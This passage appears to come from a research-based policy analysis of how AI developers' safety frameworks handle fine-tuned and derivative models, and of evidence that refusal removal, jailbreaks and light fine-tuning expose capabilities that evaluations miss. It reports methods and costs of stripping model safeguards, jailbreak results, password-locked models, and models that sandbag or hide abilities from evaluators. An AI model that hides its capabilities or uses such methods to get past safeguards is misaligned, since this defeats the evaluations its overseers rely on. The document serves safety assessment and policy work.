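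The exception is also vague, because OpenAI doesn't explain what counts as a reason to believe that capability has increased. If nobody tests the derivative, the reason has to come from other evidence, most obviously its training, such as reinforcement learning on hacking challenges.

The word "increase" is also ambiguous. Suppose a fine-tune unlocks a dangerous ability that testers failed to elicit from the base model. On Greenblatt and colleagues' broader view, the base model already had that ability, so someone at OpenAI could argue that no increase had occurred, even though the model had become more dangerous to release. OpenAI could have specified that the derivative should be compared with the score on which the group based its verdict, which is the sensible reading.

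Above the threshold, OpenAI's practice is the opposite. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its model Sol. For Astra, it extended the monitoring to all use with tools. Any further fine-tuning of such a model by this kind of reinforcement learning is therefore monitored too, whatever its purpose.

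That announcement came after the discovery that Astra might be Critical and after another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In its own announcement, OpenAI said only that it "will evolve" the framework and gave no new wording on fine-tuned models. On 1 September, OpenAI was still judging Astra by essentially the April 2025 definition of Critical. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Footnote 6 therefore seems to have stayed in place for at least several weeks after the announcement. The Frontier Governance Framework had not replaced the footnote either. Its risk assessment chapter has no equivalent rule,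 and when it came out OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach.

Anthropic's version 2.2 had a similar default, but based it on a measurement. Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment, on new and existing models as needed, to check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to get the full set of tests. A model met this standard if its results on automated tests in the risky areas had improved by at least as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring (effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing). A model that had improved less than this, and was still within the six months, needed no further testing.

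A fine-tune on bad car advice would almost certainly have passed without further tests, while an effective fine-tune for using hacking tools might have required them. The fourfold allowance was generous, however, because a model just under a threshold could cross it on a twofold gain without triggering a full assessment. Anthropic partly allowed for this by letting the person in charge of the policy order more tests at any time, or limit further training of a model that was barely below a threshold.

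Version 3.4 has no explicit rule on inheritance. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together in its risk reports, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings", so a derivative can share its base model's analysis if Anthropic can justify grouping them. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a similar effect to OpenAI's footnote. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and reassesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

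The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a company's fine-tunes of its own model mostly don't count as new models. The provider has to keep its assessment up to date as the model changes.

The Code lets a signatory skip some steps, such as bringing in independent evaluators, for a separate model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the old one on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error. The signatory must also know of no difference between the two, including in propensities and safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk. This is a better rule than footnote 6, because someone has to run at least a lightweight test on the derivative before the earlier assessment can be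 applied to it. But the rule still depends on the benchmarks, and if both models have the same hidden ability and neither shows it, they will look equally safe.

### Derivatives with bad intentions

The Code's mention of propensities matters for deliberately misaligned models. Under footnote 6, a derivative's tendencies make no difference. If OpenAI trains a below-High model to deceive its users, the model behaves worse, but nobody has a reason to believe it can do more, so the presumption holds.

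OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a developer might make to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. This means that the model can't carry out the tasks needed to cause that harm by itself. A model's tendency to undermine safeguards changes what OpenAI has to do only if the model has also reached High or Critical capability in one of the tracked categories.

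In version 3.4, Anthropic reasons similarly about AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them. Developers should argue that their systems won't do this. While the risk is merely plausible, the argument can "rely heavily on capability limitations", but later it will need monitoring, limits on what the models can access, and evidence about how they tend to behave. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers show either that nobody has trained the model, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals, or that it is unlikely for some other reason to cause a catastrophe on its own.

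Both companies therefore accept a model's lack of dangerous capabilities as a safeguard against bad intentions, at least at first. That is reasonable, but it makes a mistaken below-threshold result more serious for a misaligned derivative, which can't be relied on to behave well.

A misaligned model that stays inside Anthropic doesn't automatically appear in a risk report. Anthropic covers an internally deployed model if it could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well beyond those of the models in an earlier report. A small research model trained to lie and kept in a contained environment probably wouldn't qualify.

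### Whom the rules bind

Footnote 6 covers models that OpenAI itself distills, fine-tunes, or quantizes. Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o experiments came from OpenAI, so by the footnote's logic they would not have needed extra safety measures. A university group that ran the same experiment through OpenAI's fine-tuning service could apply the same reasoning, but OpenAI has made no promise about the group's model, only to consider whether offering the service changes its own assessment.

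The difference is also practical. OpenAI knows what data its own staff used for training, how strong the unreleased refusal-free variant was and how close the base model came to the threshold, while an outside group usually knows only what the company has published. OpenAI can also notice a "reason to believe" and respond by rerunning the tests or stopping the work. If the outside group has the weights, OpenAI may never find out what it did.

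Under version 2.2, Anthropic filtered the data customers submitted for fine-tuning and ran automated checks that the tuned model still behaved harmlessly. These checks would catch lost refusals, but that is different from detecting a gain in ability. Anthropic wrote that fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily that the developer of a model over the threshold might find it "difficult or impossible" to show that they hold once untrusted people have the weights or unmoderated fine-tuning access. Developers of open models therefore have to rely almost entirely on the capability evaluation for safety.

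The Code of Practice binds only the companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta declined. The AI Act applies to providers whether or not they signed, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model counts as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out the original's training compute, the cutoff is instead a third of a fixed threshold, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

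Very few fine-tunes come anywhere near a third. Orca's took about 2.5%, and even developers' reasoning training probably added less than 20%.

The compute used to modify a model is a reasonable guide to how much the model could have been taught, but a bad guide to which existing abilities could have been unlocked. *Bits That Count* found that a single example can be enough to elicit an ability the model already has. Because the European rules use compute to decide when a modifier becomes a provider, most people who fine-tune an open model take on none of a provider's duties to assess it, however dangerous the result. Whether anyone has considered the risk then depends on how well the original provider anticipated their changes.

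## What becomes available when a model stops refusing

The easiest change for a provider to anticipate is that a model stops refusing. Chat models decline many dangerous requests because their developers trained them to, and a little more training can undo this. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards are much easier to remove from models with downloadable weights than from closed ones, although many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove them.

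### How a refusal can look like inability

Suppose an evaluator asks two models 100 open-ended questions about pathogens. The first model could answer 60 of them correctly, but it refuses 95 and gets three of the other five right. The second never refuses but can answer only three correctly. The grader gives no marks for refusals or wrong answers, so both score 3 out of 100. If somebody trains both models to stop refusing, the first will score close to 60 and the second will still score 3.

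The extra training makes the model share knowledge it already had, without teaching it any new biology. Even so, the model becomes far more useful to someone who wants the answers.

Refusals aren't always explicit, either. The vague advice that gpt-oss-120b gave in Meta's hacking tests is easy to mistake for a failed attempt.

### Measuring the difference

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, set out to measure this effect in open models. They define a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in these capabilities between the released model and the same model without its safeguards.

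To measure that directly, they would need a set of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers. They know of no such set, and publishing one could be a security risk in itself. So they combine two cheaper measurements. For accuracy they use WMDP, a test of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless, but they serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. For compliance they put 1,111 harmful open-ended questions to the model, and an AI grader decides whether it complied or refused. The estimate is then

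effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

The first model in the example above has an accuracy of 0.6 and a compliance rate of 0.05, so the product is 0.03. If compliance rises to 0.95 and accuracy stays the same, the product is 0.57, or 19 times as much. The safety gap is the difference between the two products, 0.54.

Dombrowski and colleagues also kept refusals out of the accuracy figure. For each multiple-choice question, their software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D as the start of its reply, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. A model that is about to refuse still assigns a probability to each letter, so its answer can be scored.

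### Before and after removal

The tests covered Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The methods for removing the safeguards included fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and editing the weights directly without training. The table shows the biology results for the Llama models before and after the harmful fine-tuning. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures.

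| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Product | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.39 → 0.81 | 0.32 → 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
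| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

None of the methods for removing refusals changed any Llama model's biology accuracy by more than three points, but compliance rose sharply. The direct edit raised compliance more than fine-tuning did, to 98% for the 8B model and 99% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Testing only the released models would have revealed very little about the risk. By this measure, the 1B model scores 0.01 as released and the 405B model scores 0.03, which is practically the same, although the larger model has much more knowledge of biology. The bigger Llama models have more dangerous capability, but refusals conceal it about equally well in most of them.

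Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens with model size, which is roughly right, though the pattern is less regular than their charts suggest. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because its points overlap with those of Llama 3.3 70B. As released, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 39% of the harmful biology requests, so its gap is barely larger than the 1B model's. In the Qwen family, the smallest model complied with 74% of requests before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered its accuracy and compliance, so its gap is negative. At 72 billion parameters the gap is about 0.60, partly because the larger Qwen models refuse more as released.

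A model's score after its refusals are removed is a better guide to danger than the gap between its scores before and after, because the gap also depends on how well the original model refused. The score after removal rises from 0.33 to 0.68 across the Llama models and from 0.23 to 0.77 across the Qwen models, with only small dips.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also removed most refusals. Llama 3.1 8B as released complied with essentially none of the harmful biology requests. After training on one of two sets of harmless answers, it complied with 74% or 86% of them, depending on the set, though many of the training answers were themselves refusals. A company that adapts a model for an ordinary purpose could therefore remove most of its refusals without intending to, and publish the result. Whether deliberately misaligned models still refuse is a separate question (see "What training a model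 to be misaligned does to its capabilities").

### How far to trust the measure

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the model is as accurate on the requests it answers as on the ones it refuses. That may be false, because a model might answer only the less dangerous questions, and these might also be the ones it knows most about.

In both examples here, the gap is large however knowledge and compliance are related. If a model knows 60% of the answers and complies with 95% of the requests, it answers between 55% and 60% of the requests correctly. At 5% compliance, it answers between 0% and 5% correctly. The gap of 0.54 in the invented example could therefore be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.60. For Llama 3.1 405B, which complied with 80% of biology requests after fine-tuning, the range is wider, from 0.62 to 0.80, but even 0.62 is a large gap.

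The accuracy figure is a bigger problem. A model with no knowledge of biology that complied with every request would still score 0.25 on four-option questions by guessing at random. The raw scores therefore understate the relative gap between small and large models. After a correction for guessing, the fine-tuned 405B model scores about 2.6 times as high as the fine-tuned 1B model, compared with about twice as high on the raw figures.

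Picking the right answer out of four is also much easier than helping someone whose experiment has just failed. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in WMDP. Real assistance takes several steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones.

They also asked the models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rate the answers. The Llama models typically scored 10 to 30 points lower after fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 93% to 70% after the harmful fine-tuning, while its biology accuracy stayed at 73%, so fine-tuning had damaged the model in a way that the multiple-choice test did not detect. The damage was smaller in larger models (the 405B model lost five points), and the direct edit caused hardly any.

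### What it costs to get round a refusal

People who get past a model's refusal often receive a poor answer. Many early papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) reported success rates close to 100%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that these claims were often exaggerated. One paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried this, the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent.

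Earlier graders often counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues' grader scores a refusal as zero and any other answer as the average of two marks, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing it is.

The researchers then tested whether jailbreaks reduce a model's ability. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, whose makers had already removed its safety training, and on GPT-4o, which they gave harmless exam questions. Neither model had any reason to refuse, so a lower score had to come from lost ability. The jailbreaks that were best at getting past refusals in other tests tended to lower scores the most.

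Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, put a number on the loss. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless biology or mathematics questions, whose answers are easy to check, and then jailbroke them. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of the original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Accuracy was measured only on the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so remaining refusals don't affect the result. The worst jailbreak method reduced accuracy by 92%. On school mathematics, one jailbreak took the 70B model from about 94% correct to about 8%. Other methods barely reduced accuracy, and how often a method got the model to answer was a poor guide to how good the answers would be.

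The results above all concern prompts. A jailbreak leaves the weights alone and wraps the request in text that may confuse the model, whereas a model trained to stop refusing can be asked the question directly. Removing refusals by training should therefore reduce accuracy less, and Nikolić and colleagues found that it did, with fine-tuning largely preserving accuracy in both subjects. But their test was fairly easy, because they were removing refusals they had only just added, and they trained on correct answers from the same subject, which could have repaired some of the damage. The trivia results for the Llama models show that fine-tuning can reduce accuracy more than this.

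The accuracy models lose when jailbroken, known as the jailbreak tax, seems to be disappearing in the strongest models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using biology tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7% on average, and only about 2% under the strongest jailbreak. Nikolić and colleagues had found that the loss did not shrink between the 8B and 405B Llama models, but they used different jailbreaks on older models, so the two results may not conflict.

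Jailbreaks still reduce performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, where a model must work through many steps, a subset of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a refusal-free variant of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks meaningfully reducing capability when arguing that a model is safe. That seems right, since an attacker can keep looking for a method that reduces it less.

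### Recent measurements on open models

How much capability a model loses when someone changes its weights depends heavily on how carefully they do it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of weakening refusals on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five variants with added defences. For each combination of method and model, they searched for the version that scored highest on Souly and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1 while losing no more than 10% of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

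All 21 models could be raised above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Early results for two larger models were similar, at up to 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B.

When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on lost accuracy, some models became compliant but nearly useless. One version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. Removing a model's refusals can easily ruin it, but anyone willing to try several versions can avoid this. The paper reports the best result of a search, which shows an assessor what a determined attacker could get but overstates what a careless one would. Its harmfulness score also rewards specific and convincing answers, which can still be wrong.

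There is less evidence on the largest open models. *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* quotes an independent April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The evaluators found that an expert could reduce the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. They wrote that the modified model "appears to have retained nearly all of its capabilities". They also found that Kimi K2.5, as released, refused significantly fewer requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did. A model can evidently refuse every request on a standard test and still answer many of the questions that matter most for a capability threshold.

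### Which verdicts cover the loss of refusals

If a good refusal-free variant of a model tests below the danger threshold, that result also holds for a derivative whose only change is that it no longer refuses. OpenAI has made refusal-free variants of GPT-4o and of its open model gpt-oss (see "OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible").

The variant has to comply with harmful requests without losing capability. The fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B complied with 73% of harmful biology requests and scored 70% on trivia, while the directly edited version complied with 98% and scored 92%. An assessor with only the fine-tuned version would have tested a weaker model than outsiders could make. A jailbroken chat model can also be weaker, particularly on long agentic tasks. Assessors should therefore compare the variant with the released model on harmless work of the same kind.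 If the variant does worse, they need to make a better one or widen the safety margin.

A verdict based on tests of the released chat model does not cover derivatives that have lost their refusals, though it may still turn out to be correct for them. In the invented example with a threshold of 70, removing the refusals raised the score only from 40 to 52, so the model stayed below the threshold. An assessor who tested only the released model, which scored 40, could not have known that.

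An assessor can sometimes still support such a verdict by counting every refusal in the transcripts as a success and checking that the total stays below the threshold. If a model fully attempted 98 of 100 hacking tasks, failed them all and refused the other two, losing its refusals can add at most two points to its score. Vague answers like those of gpt-oss-120b have to be counted as refusals too. This method won't help much in biology, where chat models often refuse nearly everything. Llama 3.1 405B refused 97% of the harmful biology requests, so counting its refusals as successes would give it a score of at least 97%.

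For many open models, outsiders may have no test results for versions with the safeguards removed. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no evidence in the public documents of Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek that these companies had tested their leading open models this way.

Toh and Jain argue that the models in use drift further from the evaluated model with each generation of derivatives. The drift in refusals soon reaches a limit, because compliance can't exceed 100% and Llama 3.1 8B reached 98% in a single step. Testing a model in that state therefore accounts for nearly all the danger that lost refusals can add, however many times people modify the model afterwards. Any further increase in danger has to come from better performance on the dangerous tasks themselves.

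## Capabilities that prompting misses and fine-tuning reveals

A model that never refuses can still score below its actual ability. The assessor may not have found the right prompt, or the model may produce a good answer only once in fifty attempts. If a little fine-tuning corrects this, the fine-tuned version can score far above the base model without having learned anything new. These cases are hard to study because, when training raises a score, it is usually unclear whether the model already had the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities in models and then testing which methods recovered them.

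### Password-locked models

A password-locked model performs a task well only when a particular phrase appears in the prompt. To make one, Greenblatt and colleagues started with a strong model and a much weaker one. They collected the weak model's answers to ordinary prompts and the strong model's answers to prompts with a password at the beginning and end. Then they trained a single model to imitate both, using two kinds of example for a prompt *x*:

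(*x*, weak model's answer) and (password + *x* + password, strong model's answer)

The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four-fifths of the weak examples carried a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model had to learn the right phrase rather than react to any odd sentence.

An assessor without the password sees only the model's weak performance. The researchers can use the password to measure its full performance. To test what an assessor could recover, they fine-tuned the locked model without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

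They did this for programming problems, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A fifth task used tiny models and made-up functions. For the four realistic tasks, the strong models had about 7 billion parameters, and the weak one was usually Pythia-1B, an older model with 1 billion.

On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, because each answer is one letter, so an example contains little information and is easy to memorise. On explaining faulty code, even many demonstrations didn't fully restore the model's performance with the password. The strong model had learned that task by reinforcement learning and had surpassed the quality of the demonstrations.

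In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance on the other too, even when the two had different passwords. However, locks with separate passwords were weaker to begin with, and on MMLU, how far unlocking spread varied by subject. An assessor apparently doesn't need demonstrations of every dangerous task, but someone who fine-tunes a model on a harmless task might also unlock a dangerous one. In the experiment, though, the same training had hidden both abilities, and abilities that prompts miss in ordinary models may have no such common cause.

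Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations recovered less of the locked model's ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, an early Meta model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often fell far short of its own performance with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. They point out that this weakens Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude. The problem is worst for abilities that exceed those of the people or models supplying the examples.

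In one check, the researchers fine-tuned a locked model on the weak model's own answers, which slightly raised its score on two of the four tasks. They treat this as a quirk of the locks, but it means that training a model to give bad answers may still expose some of a hidden ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried simple forms of reinforcement learning for assessors who have no good demonstrations. In one, they had the locked model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation. It worked much less well in mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at the subject that there were hardly any correct answers to reinforce. Starting with a few mediocre demonstrations often helped.

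These password locks are probably easier to remove than natural ones, because fine-tuning created them and further fine-tuning can undo it. In the toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning. The researchers had also recently trained the strong behaviour into the model, so it may have been easier to elicit than an ability that had never been practised. A model might also detect elicitation training and conceal what it can do, which *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that models that underperform for their own reasons may be harder to unlock than password-locked ones.

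### A thousand worked solutions

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba in which nobody had deliberately hidden any abilities. They used 1,000 difficult questions, each with a long worked solution written by one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end processors.

They then made the model reason for longer. Whenever it was about to stop, their software blocked the end-of-reasoning marker and added the word "Wait", after which the model often checked its work. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition for strong high-school students), MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics). The last column is calculated from the others.

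| Test | Original | After training | With forced longer thinking | Share of gain from forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 22% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 56.6 | 59.6 | 28% |

Most of the improvement came before the model was forced to think longer. But the training examples were long chains of reasoning, and a model that imitates them thinks longer even without forcing, so the last column understates the total effect of longer thinking. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 50.0% to 56.7% is two more correct answers.

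Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model gained the ability to reason in pre-training and that their fine-tuning "just activates it". Their grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 training solutions correct, which supports this view, because so many wrong answers should have done more harm if the model had mainly been learning mathematics from them. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected also gave hardly better results, with 53.3% on AIME.

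The evidence isn't conclusive, though. The solutions came from a stronger model and could have contained techniques that Qwen lacked. The researchers had also removed every question that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already answer. The choice of examples seemed to matter too, since training on 1,000 random ones gave 36.7% on AIME, four fewer correct answers than training on the selected set. That is a little surprising if fine-tuning only brought out an ability the model already had.

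Muennighoff and colleagues gave the original model up to 64 attempts at each question and took the most common answer, but it still did worse than the fine-tuned version. An assessor who relied on prompting, even with many attempts per question, would have greatly underestimated how well the model could do at competition mathematics after seven processor-hours of fine-tuning.

### Rewards that carry no information

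Random rewards can help separate unlocking a capability from teaching it, because they carry no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. Normally, correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. In one version of the experiment, the researchers instead assigned 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability.

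Training with random rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers and 24.1 for rewarding only certain wrong answers. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little under random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to reason by writing Python code, even though it can't run any. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. In the later version of their paper, they explain that a random reward could cause this increase because GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a probability favours behaviour that was already likely.

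Using code more often can't explain the whole gain from random rewards. If the model's accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code for every answer would have raised its score from about 49% to 61%, about half the gain that random rewards produced.

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test questions in training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and gave the right final answer to 53.6%, despite seeing only part of each question. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of questions, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Shao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, because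 random and wrong rewards helped much less on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models.

Some of the apparent learning was also just adjustment to the prompt format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's pre-trained models did much worse when questions came in the standard chat format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up from the team behind the original experiment, reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Training with random rewards raised it only slightly more. An assessor could have found much of this hidden ability by trying more prompts, including ones with irrelevant text.

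Contamination probably doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards either. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, using saved copies of an OLMo model from different points in its training. In one experiment, they trained two copies on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. The later copy gained 4.5 points on average, but its best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. The earlier copy never got above 9.5%. Random rewards therefore usually have little effect but occasionally produce large gains, which may be why Wu and colleagues found them unstable. An attacker could train many times and keep the best result, if they had some way of recognising it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and treats the question as open.

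Mao and colleagues' most useful result for an assessor comes from training with ordinary, correct rewards. Two copies of OLMo both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic test. After the same reinforcement learning, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. The score before training was therefore almost useless as a guide to what a derivative could do. Mao and colleagues say the copies differed in *reachability*, which they define as the highest expected score that a fixed set of training methods can reach within a budget. Reachability is close to *C*(*m*, *B*) in "When a limit on a base model is also a limit on its derivatives", except that *C* allows any method.

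### Counting repeated attempts

Researchers often use a measure called pass@*k* to look for abilities that a model rarely shows. They let the model attempt each problem *k* times and count the problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. If the model solves problem *i* with probability *pᵢ* on each attempt, then

pass@*k* = average over problems of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*

Reinforcement learning can make a model far more reliable while leaving it able to solve fewer problems. For example, a base model that solves each of ten problems in 10% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 10%. If reinforcement learning produces a model that solves six of those problems 90% of the time and never solves the other four, pass@1 rises to 54%. But the trained model's pass@*k* can never exceed 60%, while the base model's reaches 61% with nine attempts and over 99% with 64.

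*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts.

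A model given enough attempts will sometimes guess a right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 very hard school-mathematics problems it had solved. The base model also assigned quite a high probability to the trained model's answers. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds. A distilled model, by contrast, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

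### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Several experiments from 2026 support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got right only after reinforcement learning. The version without that training solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The paper allows that longer training can add modest improvements of its own.

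Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models their developers had started from. All the starting models could reason at length, a case that Yue and colleagues had left open. Yang divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing an answer before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part, minus the problems that only the starting model solved, never exceeded 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had appeared to solve, and confirmed about five of them.

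The change within an answer can also be small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write answers but replaced its next token with the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices differed. On 120 AIME problems, replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. A simple prompt might have produced that opening word, but most of the gain depended on later tokens, which the researchers needed the trained model to choose.

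Some of the opposing evidence comes from longer training. NVIDIA says its Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL) method expanded the range of problems models could solve, although progress eventually levelled off. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) lists ProRL among the evidence that training can bring out behaviour the base model doesn't produce even under extensive sampling. In Yang's comparison, when the second version of ProRL was tested at the token limit used in its training, all of its gain on physics came from finishing more answers within that limit. But Yang tested only physics and mathematics, so the model could have gained new abilities elsewhere.

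GRPO's formula shows why ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with problems that the model rarely or never solves. The training signal for an answer with reward *rᵢ* is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − average reward) / (standard deviation + a small constant)

If every attempt fails, all the rewards and their average are 0, so the signal for every answer is also 0. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group about 92% of the time, and when that happens it learns nothing from the problem.

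Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got past this by using worked solutions from a teacher. They looked for problems that a model could solve only after many attempts, or not within 256, and trained it on solutions to 20 of them before starting reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The solutions added outside information, so this doesn't show that rewards alone can teach a model new reasoning. But that distinction wouldn't matter to an attacker, and an expert could write 20 solutions in a reasonable amount of time.

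Even ordinary reinforcement learning may teach a model more than the total number of problems it solves suggests. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that a trained model can solve some problems it previously couldn't solve in 256 attempts, but that overtraining makes it unable to solve others, which hides the gains in the total. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a partly pre-trained model. When the model was first fine-tuned on correct solutions, reinforcement learning had its usual effect of raising pass@1 without widening the range of problems the model could solve.

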